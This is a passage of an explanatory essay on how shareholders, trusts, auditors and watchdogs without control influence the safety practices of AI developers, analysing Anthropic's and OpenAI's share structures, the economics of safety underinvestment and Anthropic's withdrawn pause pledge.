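# How investors, auditors and watchdogs without control influence the safety practices of AI developers

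## Who controls the AI developers, and what influence without control means

Seven companies stand out among the developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Five are large technology groups with other businesses: Alphabet, the parent of Google; Amazon; Meta, which owns Facebook; Microsoft; and SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI. The other two, OpenAI and Anthropic, depend mainly on income from their own AI models, ChatGPT and Claude. Many people and organizations outside the leadership of these companies want them to take more care, including pension funds with small shareholdings, certification firms, researchers and campaign groups. None of them can order a company to do anything, but they can sometimes persuade or pressure the people who make its decisions. Their chances of success depend a good deal on who those people are.

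Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the standard account of how a corporation works. A board of directors picks and oversees the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. Shareholders normally elect the board. *Control* is the power to decide a matter alone, and it usually comes from electing most of the board or holding most of the votes. Control can differ from matter to matter, so a party can control one decision at a company and have no say in another.

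*Influence without control* is the ability to change what a company does when others hold the power to decide. OpenAI's staff had it in November 2023. The board, which then had full legal control, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, as Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, recounts, and the board took him back. The employees had no vote on the matter. (They were also pushing against the directors who had worried about safety, so influence of this kind has no fixed direction.)

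Outsiders without control hold different rights in a company. A *minority shareholder* owns too few voting shares to decide a vote alone. The Straits Times article *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* mentions one example, activist shareholders who raised child safety at Meta's annual meetings for years while the company pushed back. *Non-voting stock* carries a claim on a company's value but generally no vote; Amazon and Google own such stock in Anthropic. A *board observer* attends board meetings and receives the papers but cannot vote. Microsoft held an observer's seat at OpenAI from late 2023 until July 2024.

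Other outsiders own no stake in the developers. An *auditor* is an outside body that checks a company's claims or practices against a stated standard and reports a conclusion. For example, the certification firm Schellman certified Anthropic in January 2025 against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. A *watchdog*, such as the Future of Life Institute, scrutinises developers in public without a vote or privileged access. The institute is a nonprofit that publishes grades of the companies' safety work.

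All of them want to change *safety practices*, meaning whatever a developer does to prevent serious harm from its models: testing, safeguards, security, release decisions, incident reporting and pauses. One product launch can involve several of these. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two variants of the same model, on 9 November 2026, it made a release decision to offer Mythos only to vetted organisations, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic also reported that the models had passed rigorous safety tests and that it had built new monitoring tools beforehand, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica*. These are the company's own statements, whereas a *verified change* is one that somebody outside the company has confirmed.

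### Founders' votes and everyone else's

Founders of technology companies often keep control through supervoting stock. The company sells shares with one vote each to the public and reserves a class with many votes each for the founders. If a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and the other 90 shares carry one vote each, the founder casts 100 of the 190 votes, or 53%, while owning a tenth of the equity. Mark Zuckerberg holds such stock at Meta, as The Next Web notes in *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

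Big investors have fought multi-class share structures for years without much success. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Across all industries the figure was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports these figures. It also reports that, since 1980, technology companies that listed with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that founder control raises returns, since companies that investors badly want to own are better able to insist on it. But it helps explain why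 a threat not to buy the shares seldom changes a founder's mind.

| Company | Who can decide | How the votes stand |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, co-founders, if they agree | Together slightly more than half of the votes, mostly through shares with ten votes each |
| Amazon | No single holder | One vote a share; nobody is near a majority |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, founder and chief executive | About three-fifths of the votes, through shares with ten votes each |
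| Microsoft | No single holder | One vote a share; nobody is near a majority |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Elon Musk, founder and chief executive | The 2026 share offering concentrated power with him (The Straits Times) |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | It appoints every director (Gioino) |
| Anthropic | Divided between the seven co-founders and a trust | Founders: 50.1% of general votes through one special share. Trust: four of seven directors, one of them subject to consent (Infobae) |

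The figures for Alphabet and Meta are rounded from their 2025 proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before an annual meeting, and they change slightly as founders sell or convert shares. For outsiders, the most important difference is that a coalition of ordinary shareholders could in principle outvote management or replace the board at Amazon and Microsoft, but not at the other companies. At Meta, for example, even a large coalition could not do so without Zuckerberg.

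### OpenAI since 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic are both *public benefit corporations*. The directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and the public purpose stated in its charter. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty.

In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, in Gadinis's view they would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing his offer, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered factors besides price. They are allowed to put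 safety first, but their duty doesn't specify how much weight they must give it.

Before October 2025, the directors of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's for-profit arm. When OpenAI finished converting into a public benefit corporation that month, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through its power to appoint every director. Gioino reports that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also veto safety decisions. At the restructuring, OpenAI put the Foundation's stake at about 26% and Microsoft's at roughly 27%, with employees and other investors holding the rest. Microsoft could not elect any directors despite its larger stake. Later sales of new shares will have diluted both stakes.

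Nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board. This weakens the Foundation as a check, because the people who could dismiss the company's directors are mostly those same directors. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who wrote a paper on these arrangements with Idan Reiter, worries instead that little would stop a future Foundation from acting as drastically against investors as the 2023 board did. He also expects that OpenAI may ask the state attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement if it struggles to sell shares at a good price.

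AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a statement of 8 June 2026 in which OpenAI said it had recently submitted a confidential S-1, the registration statement that US law requires before a public sale of shares. The company had not settled the timing and added that "it may be a while". A confidential draft goes to the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, so investors cannot yet use it to see how OpenAI would divide the votes.

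### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it in November. It scheduled its first day of trading on Nasdaq for 19 November, according to Infobae's *Los siete fundadores de Anthropic tendrán la mitad de los votos* (2026). The S-1 creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale to the public.

Anthropic is selling Class A shares. Each carries one vote and a full claim on the company's value, but all Class A shares together have 49.9% of the votes on general matters, however many Anthropic issues. The filing warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders. The October draft left the price and number of shares blank, and the November amendments added them: 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The amendments kept the division of votes, and Financial Express,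 which reviewed the revised prospectus, reports the same percentages.

Class N stock has the same economic rights as Class A but no vote, except where the law requires one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its holders as "primarily strategic business partners", and they include Amazon and Google. If a partner sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the stock generally converts to Class A, so the buyer gets a vote. Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit.

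By a rough estimate, around two-fifths of Anthropic's shares are Class N, which has no vote. Observer's valuation of $1.02 trillion, at $78 a share, implies about 13 billion shares outstanding, and the founders' disclosed percentages imply that about 7.5 billion of those are Class A.

Class F is a single share with no economic rights and 50.1% of the general votes. It belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are the seven co-founders: Dario Amodei (the chief executive), Daniela Amodei (the president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ordinary supervoting stock loses voting power as founders sell or the company issues more shares, but Class F does not. Lichtenberg calculates that the founders could give away 98% of their shares and still keep their say over the controlling vote. Each founder also has Class A shares worth 1.6% of the total votes, according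 to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Those shares add 11.2% in total, so the founders have about 61% of the votes if they vote together, and everyone else has about 39%.

Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and the majority decides, so Dario Amodei cannot direct the Class F share by himself. If no majority forms, Founder LLC generally has to split its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders. A deadlock among the founders is therefore the one obvious way the public's votes could decide an outcome. The share lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

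Class T is also a single share without economic rights. It belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and it lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees cannot sell the share, and it has no expiry date. In late October one seat was vacant, and the four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry, concludes from a close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. The list of trustees supports that view, although Fontaine and Stubbs both know about other dangerous technologies.

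Class E goes to employees other than the co-founders. It has no economic rights and carries votes on a few limited matters only.

### Who can override whom at Anthropic

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) rightly says that the founders' and the trust's powers cannot be added together. The founders' 50.1% applies to general shareholder votes, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. The trust chooses most of the directors but has no other power. Trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, and they cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They can only replace directors with others who might do so.

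The trust's majority on the board is also weaker than it looks. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three. But one of the trust's four, who could break a tie, cannot join or leave the board without the consent of the board's nominating committee. AP, whose reporting Infobae draws on, expects the founders to control that committee, and Daniela Amodei sits on it. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors in that role, but it exempts companies where one party elects most of the board, and Anthropic has used the exemption, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. If the company and the trust disagree over the tie-breaking seat, the employees vote. The trust can therefore fill only three seats on its own, the same number as the founders.

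A vacancy can remove even the trust's nominal majority. In early October 2026, the trust had not filled one of its four seats, so the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three others. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties, according to a reading of its text in *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026).

Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but neither the public nor the partners with Class N stock can.

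Before the listing, outside investors had a way to remove the trust, at least on paper. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 post by the trust's lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described a failsafe that let a supermajority of stockholders override the trustees. The required supermajority was to grow over time. In the autumn 2026 charter, loops found only a clause that needed the trust's own consent, and inferred that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by then. If Class F votes count toward the supermajority, investors can no longer reach it without the founders.

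Once the founders are gone and Class F lapses, its votes pass to the ordinary shareholders, but the board then divides into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's Reuters report. Shareholders could then replace only about a third of the directors in any one year. The trust, whose share never expires, would become the strongest single party.

### A trust that others can overrule, and a partner without votes

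The trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, which is the usual sign of control, but it does not meet the definition because it cannot decide alone on a question that sets it against the founders. Gadinis makes a similar argument to AP, saying that the trust can hold the company to account only up to a point because in a dispute it would have to remove directors, and its majority might not be enough to do so. The trust controls three board seats and has influence, possibly a lot, over the rest of what Anthropic does. The founders control general shareholder votes, and no single party controls the company.

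Fried argues in his interview with Gioino that this weakness is a virtue. His examples are the OpenAI board of 2023 and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it promised that independent directors could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts, state divestments and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the partner the rights permanently. Fried thinks that guardians who know investors can remove them will back off in time, and so keep some power to push a company "in a certain direction".

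Fried's argument deserves some caution because it rests on three companies, one of which (Anthropic) had not faced a test. Fried also made it in June 2026, when a supermajority of investors could remove the trustees. Under the November structure, the founders, with the employees, can overrule the trust, which is meant to hold them to account. A trust in that position may well give way too, but to management rather than Wall Street. Whether that is good for safety depends on whether the founders or the trustees care more about safety, which no share structure can determine.

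Conversely, a company may be unable to do without a partner that has no votes. Anthropic's filing of 10 November disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing power and the infrastructure around it, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. (Mowshowitz had counted roughly $800 billion in the October draft.) Anthropic lists its dependence on a few suppliers of computing power (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) as a risk, according to Kommersant's *Anthropic заявила о планах привлечь до $90 млрд на IPO*. Google and Microsoft were also among seven companies that agreed to buy another $26 billion of Class N stock alongside the public offering, Rzeczpospolita reported, so they will own more of Anthropic but still have no vote.

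These partners fit the definition of influence without control. A supplier could make some of Anthropic's plans impossible by withholding computing power, but it couldn't choose what Anthropic did instead, because it can't appoint a director, pass a resolution or order a model withdrawn. If a supply agreement gave Google the right to forbid a particular release, however, Google would control that decision without owning any voting shares. Without such a clause, a partner has to bargain, though it has more bargaining power than almost anyone with a vote.

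## Where shareholder value and safety diverge

An investor with bargaining power can push a developer to be more careful or less. A profit-seeking investor's choice depends on whether safety raises the value of the shares, and it often does. Gad Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, argues in an article for ECGI, a network of researchers on corporate governance, that a profit-seeking owner backs safety mainly to protect the value of the holding, since carelessness can bring scandal, lawsuits and hostile regulation. Even a developer that cared only about its share price would test its models and protect them from theft.

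But it would probably stop too soon. A company underinvests in safety when it rejects precautions that cost less than the harm they would prevent, including harm to people other than its owners. There are five reasons to expect AI developers to underinvest, each with a serious objection.

### Why a developer might spend too little

Most of the harm from a serious accident would fall on people who own no part of the developer. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a power grid, the grid's customers lose far more than the developer does, and their losses don't appear in its accounts. Liability law is meant to fix this by letting victims recover their losses from whoever is responsible. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors it could face lawsuits over harm from its models, so liability gives the company some reason to prevent that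 harm. But victims must have lost enough to make suing worthwhile, and they must be able to show what caused the loss. The grid's customers would have to prove that the model made the difference, rather than the criminal's own skill or the grid's neglected software.

A serious accident at one AI developer can also hurt its competitors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warned investors about this in its S-1 prospectus. The company said a serious incident involving any developer's most advanced AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. This gives Anthropic's owners a reason to care about accidents at other companies as well as their own. It also means that when Anthropic pays for safety, OpenAI and Google get some of the benefit for free.

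Shareholders also have *limited liability*, which means they can lose what they put into a company but owe nothing further if it goes bankrupt. Once a harm is large enough to bankrupt the company, its owners lose no more if the harm is ten times larger. BP's bill for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill had reached about $65 billion by 2018, and BP stayed in business. A developer worth $1 trillion could in principle absorb several accidents of that size, so limited liability weakens its owners' caution only about catastrophes. Founders have an extra reason for care, because most of their wealth is usually in one company. Limited liability still matters a lot for AI, because catastrophes are a large part of what worries people about advanced systems.

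Safety precautions take time, which competitors can use to get ahead. In its revised prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on continuing to build the most advanced models, according to Financial Express. It also warned that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A developer that spends an extra six months on testing therefore bears the commercial cost of the delay, which may not make the world safer if a less careful company releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

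Regulation is the natural answer to that problem, because a test that every company must run gives none of them an advantage. But it has to cover all the serious competitors, and U.S. or EU rules are hard to apply to a model that anyone can download. In an AP story on Boston 25 News, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, wondered whether American developers would rethink their guardrails as they face open Chinese models that will probably answer any question.

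Buyers won't pay extra for safety they can't see, and they can't easily tell a safe model from one that only sounds safe. A bank can find out in an afternoon whether Claude writes better code than its rivals, but it has no practical way to measure the chance that Claude would help a stranger build a weapon. Even the developer may not know. Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that some capabilities may come to light only after release, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

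Shareholder value and safety seem to diverge less when the harm falls on customers, such as when an AI agent deletes a company's records, because customers punish companies they stop trusting. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expects failures by AI agents to cost investors money through lost trust among business customers, as well as through legal liability, tighter regulation, slower deployment and higher security costs. He adds that safety is central to Anthropic's brand. The argument is less convincing for harm to third parties. In explaining why Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, Mowshowitz mentions the practical quality of its models compared with OpenAI's and problems over data retention with one of them, but not danger to outsiders. This is one commentator's account of one quarter, but it is consistent with customers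 mostly punishing companies for risks that the customers themselves face.

Finally, revenue from an early release arrives within weeks, while the accident that a slower company would have avoided may be years away. But incidents can also be expensive immediately. Anthropic warned that it might have to withdraw, retrain or modify a model at significant cost. Share prices can also reflect expectations of long-term profits. The $1.02 trillion valuation before Anthropic's listing was about fifteen times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, which makes sense only if investors were thinking about profits many years ahead.

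Foresight of this kind works better for common accidents than for rare ones. If a company skips a precaution against a one-in-a-hundred disaster, nothing goes wrong 99 times out of 100, and its managers look shrewd for saving the money. Had they paid for the precaution, they would have had no visible result to justify the expense.

The objections are therefore strongest for frequent, visible harm to paying customers, where profit-seeking owners and safety campaigners want much the same thing, and weakest for rare but enormous harm to people who are not customers.

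### A worked example

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Reuters expected Anthropic to be worth $1.5 trillion in late October. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer worth that much has a 1% chance of its models causing $20 trillion of harm, and that $50 billion of safety work would cut the chance to 0.5%.

The safety work costs $50 billion and prevents 0.5% of $20 trillion in expected harm, or $100 billion, so it is worthwhile for society. But the developer's owners can lose at most the company's entire value of $1.5 trillion. The work therefore saves them at most 0.5% of that, or $7.5 billion, and they decline to pay for it.

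The owners have some interest in safety, since they would approve the same work if it cost less than $7.5 billion. Tougher courts wouldn't change their decision, because the $7.5 billion figure is already based on the owners losing everything. They would break even only if the company were worth $10 trillion.

Suppose $10 trillion of the harm falls on other listed companies, through ruined equipment, lost sales or a financial panic. An investor who owns the same fraction of every listed company, including the developer, counts those losses too. The safety work now reduces expected losses across all listed companies by 0.5% of $11.5 trillion, or $57.5 billion. A pension fund that owns 1% of each company would give up $500 million through its stake in the developer and avoid $575 million in expected losses, so it accepts the trade.

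| Whose losses count | Expected loss avoided | Gain or loss after the $50 billion cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | $100 billion | +$50 billion |
| The developer's owners' | At most $7.5 billion | At best −$42.5 billion |
| The owners' of all listed companies | $57.5 billion | +$7.5 billion |

### Investors who own a piece of everything

Writers on investment call such a shareholder a *universal owner*. Large index funds come close, because they buy most listed companies roughly in proportion to each company's size. The idea appeals to safety advocates because it does not depend on generosity. Even a selfish investor with a broad enough portfolio would want developers to take more care than would maximize their own share prices.

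The case is weaker than the example suggests. If other listed companies lost less than $8.5 trillion, the universal owner would also decline the safety work. The calculation also assumes that the $10 trillion is these companies' loss after any compensation. If they lost $10 trillion and then recovered the developer's last $1.5 trillion in court, that money would only move from one part of the portfolio to another. The safety work would then save the universal owner $50 billion in total, the same as its cost.

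A universal owner also ignores harm that doesn't affect the stock market. In the example, $8.5 trillion of harm falls on households, governments and unlisted businesses. Deaths count only to the extent that companies lose workers and customers. An epidemic in a poor country with few listed companies would barely affect the value of a global portfolio, however many people it killed.

The people who manage index funds have weaker incentives than the people whose money they manage. Suppose a fund company holds 5% of the whole market for its clients. The clients gain 5% of $7.5 billion, or $375 million, from the safety work. If the company charges 0.05% a year, it earns $187,500 a year on that gain, which wouldn't pay for much of a campaign against a trillion-dollar company. The campaign won't win clients either, because rival funds that track the same index get the same benefit without paying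 for it. *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023), an article about climate change by law professor Roberto Tallarita, raises a legal difficulty as well. A fund company typically runs many funds with different holdings, and their interests can conflict. A fund that owns only technology stocks may lose from a precaution that helps a fund that owns the whole market.

The most damaging objection is probably that the universal owner also profits from faster AI. By late 2026, AI stocks had produced nearly three quarters of the year's gains in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to The New Republic. Suppose the other companies in the portfolio are worth a combined $100 trillion. If safety work delays AI enough to lower their value by 0.01%, the loss is $10 billion, which exceeds the net gain of $7.5 billion. Whether a universal owner favours caution therefore depends on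 how it weighs the chance of disaster against the profits from faster AI, and sensible investors could disagree.

Common ownership has another drawback. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) points out that managers who try to maximise the combined value of their shareholders' portfolios can avoid some coordination failures between companies, but can also exploit joint monopoly power without any agreement that antitrust law could catch. For AI, these two effects may be hard to separate. If the common shareholders of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft got all three to release models more slowly, they might prevent a reckless race, but they might also raise prices.

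Company law doesn't require directors to think like universal owners. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued the company's leaders in Delaware, arguing that they should consider the damage Meta's pursuit of profit did to the rest of its diversified shareholders' portfolios. The court dismissed his case in 2024 and held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to consider such damage, but nothing requires them to favour their shareholders' portfolios.

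This suggests that universal owners are more useful for cheap measures that apply to everyone, such as a common standard for reporting incidents, than for expensive delays. An investor's estimates of costs and benefits can be well off and a cheap measure can still be worth supporting, and it doesn't put much of the investor's AI profits at risk.

### Shareholders who care about more than money

Many actual shareholders, unlike a universal owner, aren't entirely selfish, and Hart and Zingales start their main argument from this point. Milton Friedman argued in a 1970 essay that executives work for the shareholders and should do what the shareholders want, which is generally to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. Hart and Zingales agree that executives should serve shareholders' wishes, but they point out that the people who own shares, often through a pension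 fund, also buy electric cars and free-range chicken at some cost to themselves. If one of them would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution, she might well want a company she partly owns to do the same.

Friedman's answer was that the company should earn the money and shareholders who want to do good can give it away. Hart and Zingales accept this where doing good is separable from the business, as with a company's gifts to charity, but reject it where shareholders can't undo the damage as cheaply as the company could avoid it. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass killings. Walmart may do more good by ending those sales than shareholders would by donating the profits to gun control. An AI catastrophe, such as the release of a pathogen designed with AI, is an even clearer case, because no donation can recall the pathogen once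 it has spread.

They set this out in a small model. A company chooses between a clean action and a dirty one. The clean action earns the profit π_clean and harms nobody, while the dirty action earns π_dirty and does harm worth d to people outside the company. Each shareholder counts a dollar of harm to others as λ dollars of her own, where λ lies between 0 and 1. She votes for the clean action if

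λ > (π_dirty − π_clean) / d

Hart and Zingales assume that a shareholder feels responsible only for a share of the harm equal to her share of the company. Shareholders who care equally about other people therefore vote the same way, whether they own ten shares or ten million.

In the worked example, the dirty action is skipping the safety work. This saves the company $50 billion and costs its owners $7.5 billion in expected losses, so the extra profit is $42.5 billion. The expected harm to everyone else is $92.5 billion. The ratio of extra profit to harm is 0.46, so a shareholder who values a stranger's dollar at 46 cents or more of her own money would vote for the safety work, even though it lowers the value of her shares.

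Hart and Zingales also assume that people feel responsible only for decisions they take part in. A shareholder may vote for the clean action, yet pay full price for shares in a dirty company whose policy she had no part in choosing. If so, share prices don't reflect what shareholders care about, and a company guided by its share price may choose an action that most of its owners would vote against. Hart and Zingales therefore want shareholders to vote on company policy. In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales (2022) later observe that investors have begun pressing companies for changes that may reduce market value, which is hard to explain if shareholders want only money.

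Critics can object that it is hard to hold a company with several goals accountable for any of them, and that managers will justify whatever suits them as ethical. Hart and Zingales call the worry legitimate and propose shareholder votes as the remedy. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits*, shareholders who care only about profit can vote down the additional goals, and if shareholders approve them, managers haven't imposed them.

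Friedman's followers would also leave such harms to government. Hart and Zingales doubt that the political process is efficient enough and think some goals are too hard to write into a regulation. Their doubts are reasonable, but governments have an advantage here because shareholder votes represent people in proportion to their wealth, while nearly everybody is exposed to a disaster on the scale of the worked example.

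Shareholders may also lack the knowledge to vote well. In his ECGI article, Weiss distinguishes unsafe decisions caused by the wrong priorities from those caused by a failure to understand the danger. He is writing about independent guardians like Anthropic's trustees, who may know less about the product than the founders and investors whose money is at stake. The problem is greater for a retired teacher with a pension, who may care a great deal about strangers and still have no idea whether $50 billion of safety work would halve a risk or do nothing.

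Even if these problems had solutions, shareholder votes couldn't decide much where founders hold the majority. Anthropic's course depends on how much its seven founders care about other people, whatever the public shareholders think. The founders have committed to give away 80% of their wealth, according to AP's report on Boston 25 News, which suggests that personal luxury isn't their main aim. But the commitment doesn't remove the temptation to seek more wealth, because a bigger fortune would let them give more to good causes.

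### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic was unusually open with investors about the conflict between shareholder value and safety. Its stated public benefit purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) noted that the company's prospectus gives no assurance that it will achieve this purpose. In Japan, Toyo Keizai's *アンソロピック､公益性重視で"独特なガバナンス"の全容* reported that Anthropic listed among its important risks that serving the public benefit can hurt the share price.

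An investor who buys the shares after reading that has little ground to complain if the company later gives up profit for safety. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors may want a lower price in return. Weiss doubts that the legal form matters much. Under the business judgment rule, courts generally don't second-guess decisions that directors made in good faith and with reasonable care, so directors of an ordinary corporation can also defend a safety measure as good for long-term value. Being a public benefit corporation gives Anthropic's directors a second defence, but having that defence doesn't require them to put safety ahead of profit. Kreps told AP that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

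Most of what Anthropic wrote about danger describes accidents as bad for business. It warned that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and results, and that its models might improve too fast for it to put adequate safeguards in place. Investors could read this as evidence that safety and profit go together. But David Hsu, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told CBS News by email that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Mowshowitz thinks the company wanted to sound as normal as possible and played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

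The length of the risk warnings in Anthropic's filing is weak evidence of what its managers believe. The warnings fill 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing. But Jay Ritter told CBS News that companies selling shares for the first time commonly publish sprawling lists of risks. Investors can also sue over a danger that a company hid, so Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted a thorough list regardless of the managers' views.

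Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage, while many of its computing costs are fixed. If it withdrew a model for safety reasons, it would lose the income from that model but still have to pay those costs. Many customers have no long-term contract and can leave at any time, and the five largest provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. However, Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the public offering. That is nearly twice what it must pay on its computing and related commitments in the year to September 2027. The company looks able to afford a pause of a few months, but probably not one of a few years.

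Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Anthropic's prospectus does not specify who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told him that he had seen no explicit requirement to refer such a decision to the board. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members in late October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

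OpenAI's rules are more definite. The chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto the release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that she worries about the judgement of people who serve on both the Foundation's board and the company's, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, which should reduce that risk.

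### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once promised to make a large sacrifice for safety. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it means to have in place as its models become more capable, and earlier versions committed it to pause training if a model crossed certain thresholds before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic removed that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). *Longitudinal review*, an anonymous article critical of Anthropic, describes the change as a move from hard commitments to public goals.

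Anthropic said one reason was that parts of its earlier theory of how the policy would bring about change had not worked, according to *Longitudinal review*. It also argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, those others would set the pace of development, which could make the world less safe.

Here a developer is using the argument about rivals and delay to explain its own conduct. A cynic would say that Anthropic found a public-spirited excuse for a decision that also protected its revenue. Anthropic's defenders would say that the reasoning is sound, because a pause helps nobody if it only changes who builds the dangerous model first. Both accounts predict the same behaviour, so the change of policy can't show which is right. A better test would be a situation where they predict different behaviour, for example if Anthropic had a clear lead and could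 pause without being overtaken, or if its competitors offered to slow down together.

Anthropic has said that it wants the second of these. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for the industry to "pace the frontier" by coordinating how fast the most advanced models improve. According to Mowshowitz, the S-1 makes clear that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but will not slow down on its own. This position is consistent with Anthropic's stated reasons, but it is also fairly comfortable, since the company would make the larger sacrifice of slowing down only if its competitors did too.

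How Anthropic ended the pledge may matter more to outsiders than why. The company had written the pledge itself and could remove it. An investor who had bought shares because of the pledge could sell them or complain, but could not hold the company to the old wording.

### Share prices after incidents and pauses

Share prices could, in principle, help to measure how far safety and shareholder value diverge. In an event study, economists compare a company's share price after some news with the price they would have expected from movements in the market as a whole. If investors thought that safety made a developer more valuable, its shares should fall after an accident and hold up after a careful pause. There is little share-price data for the specialist developers, because Anthropic's shares have traded only since November 2026 and OpenAI's don't trade on any exchange. AI is only one of several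 businesses at Alphabet and Microsoft, so its effect on their share prices is harder to isolate.

Two falls in Alphabet's share price show how hard the results are to interpret. On 8 February 2023 its shares fell by more than 7% after people spotted a factual error in an advertisement for Google's chatbot, Bard. On 26 February 2024 they fell by more than 4%, four days after Google stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people because some had been historically inaccurate. Neither mistake put anyone in danger. Investors may have been punishing carelessness, but they may equally have decided that Google was falling behind OpenAI and Microsoft, which would give managers a reason to hurry.

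Even a perfect event study would measure only what shareholders expect to lose. If a developer's share price held steady after an accident that badly hurt people outside the company, that would show that shareholders expected the losses to fall on others.

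## How a party without control wins a concession

When a developer's owners won't pay for a precaution, outsiders can sometimes get it by making refusal worse for the developer than agreement. They usually do this through *engagement*, which means talking directly with a company to ask for a change, backed by something they can do if it refuses. Pension funds have engaged with oil companies, banks and food producers for decades, and most of the evidence on how well engagement works comes from industries like those rather than from AI.

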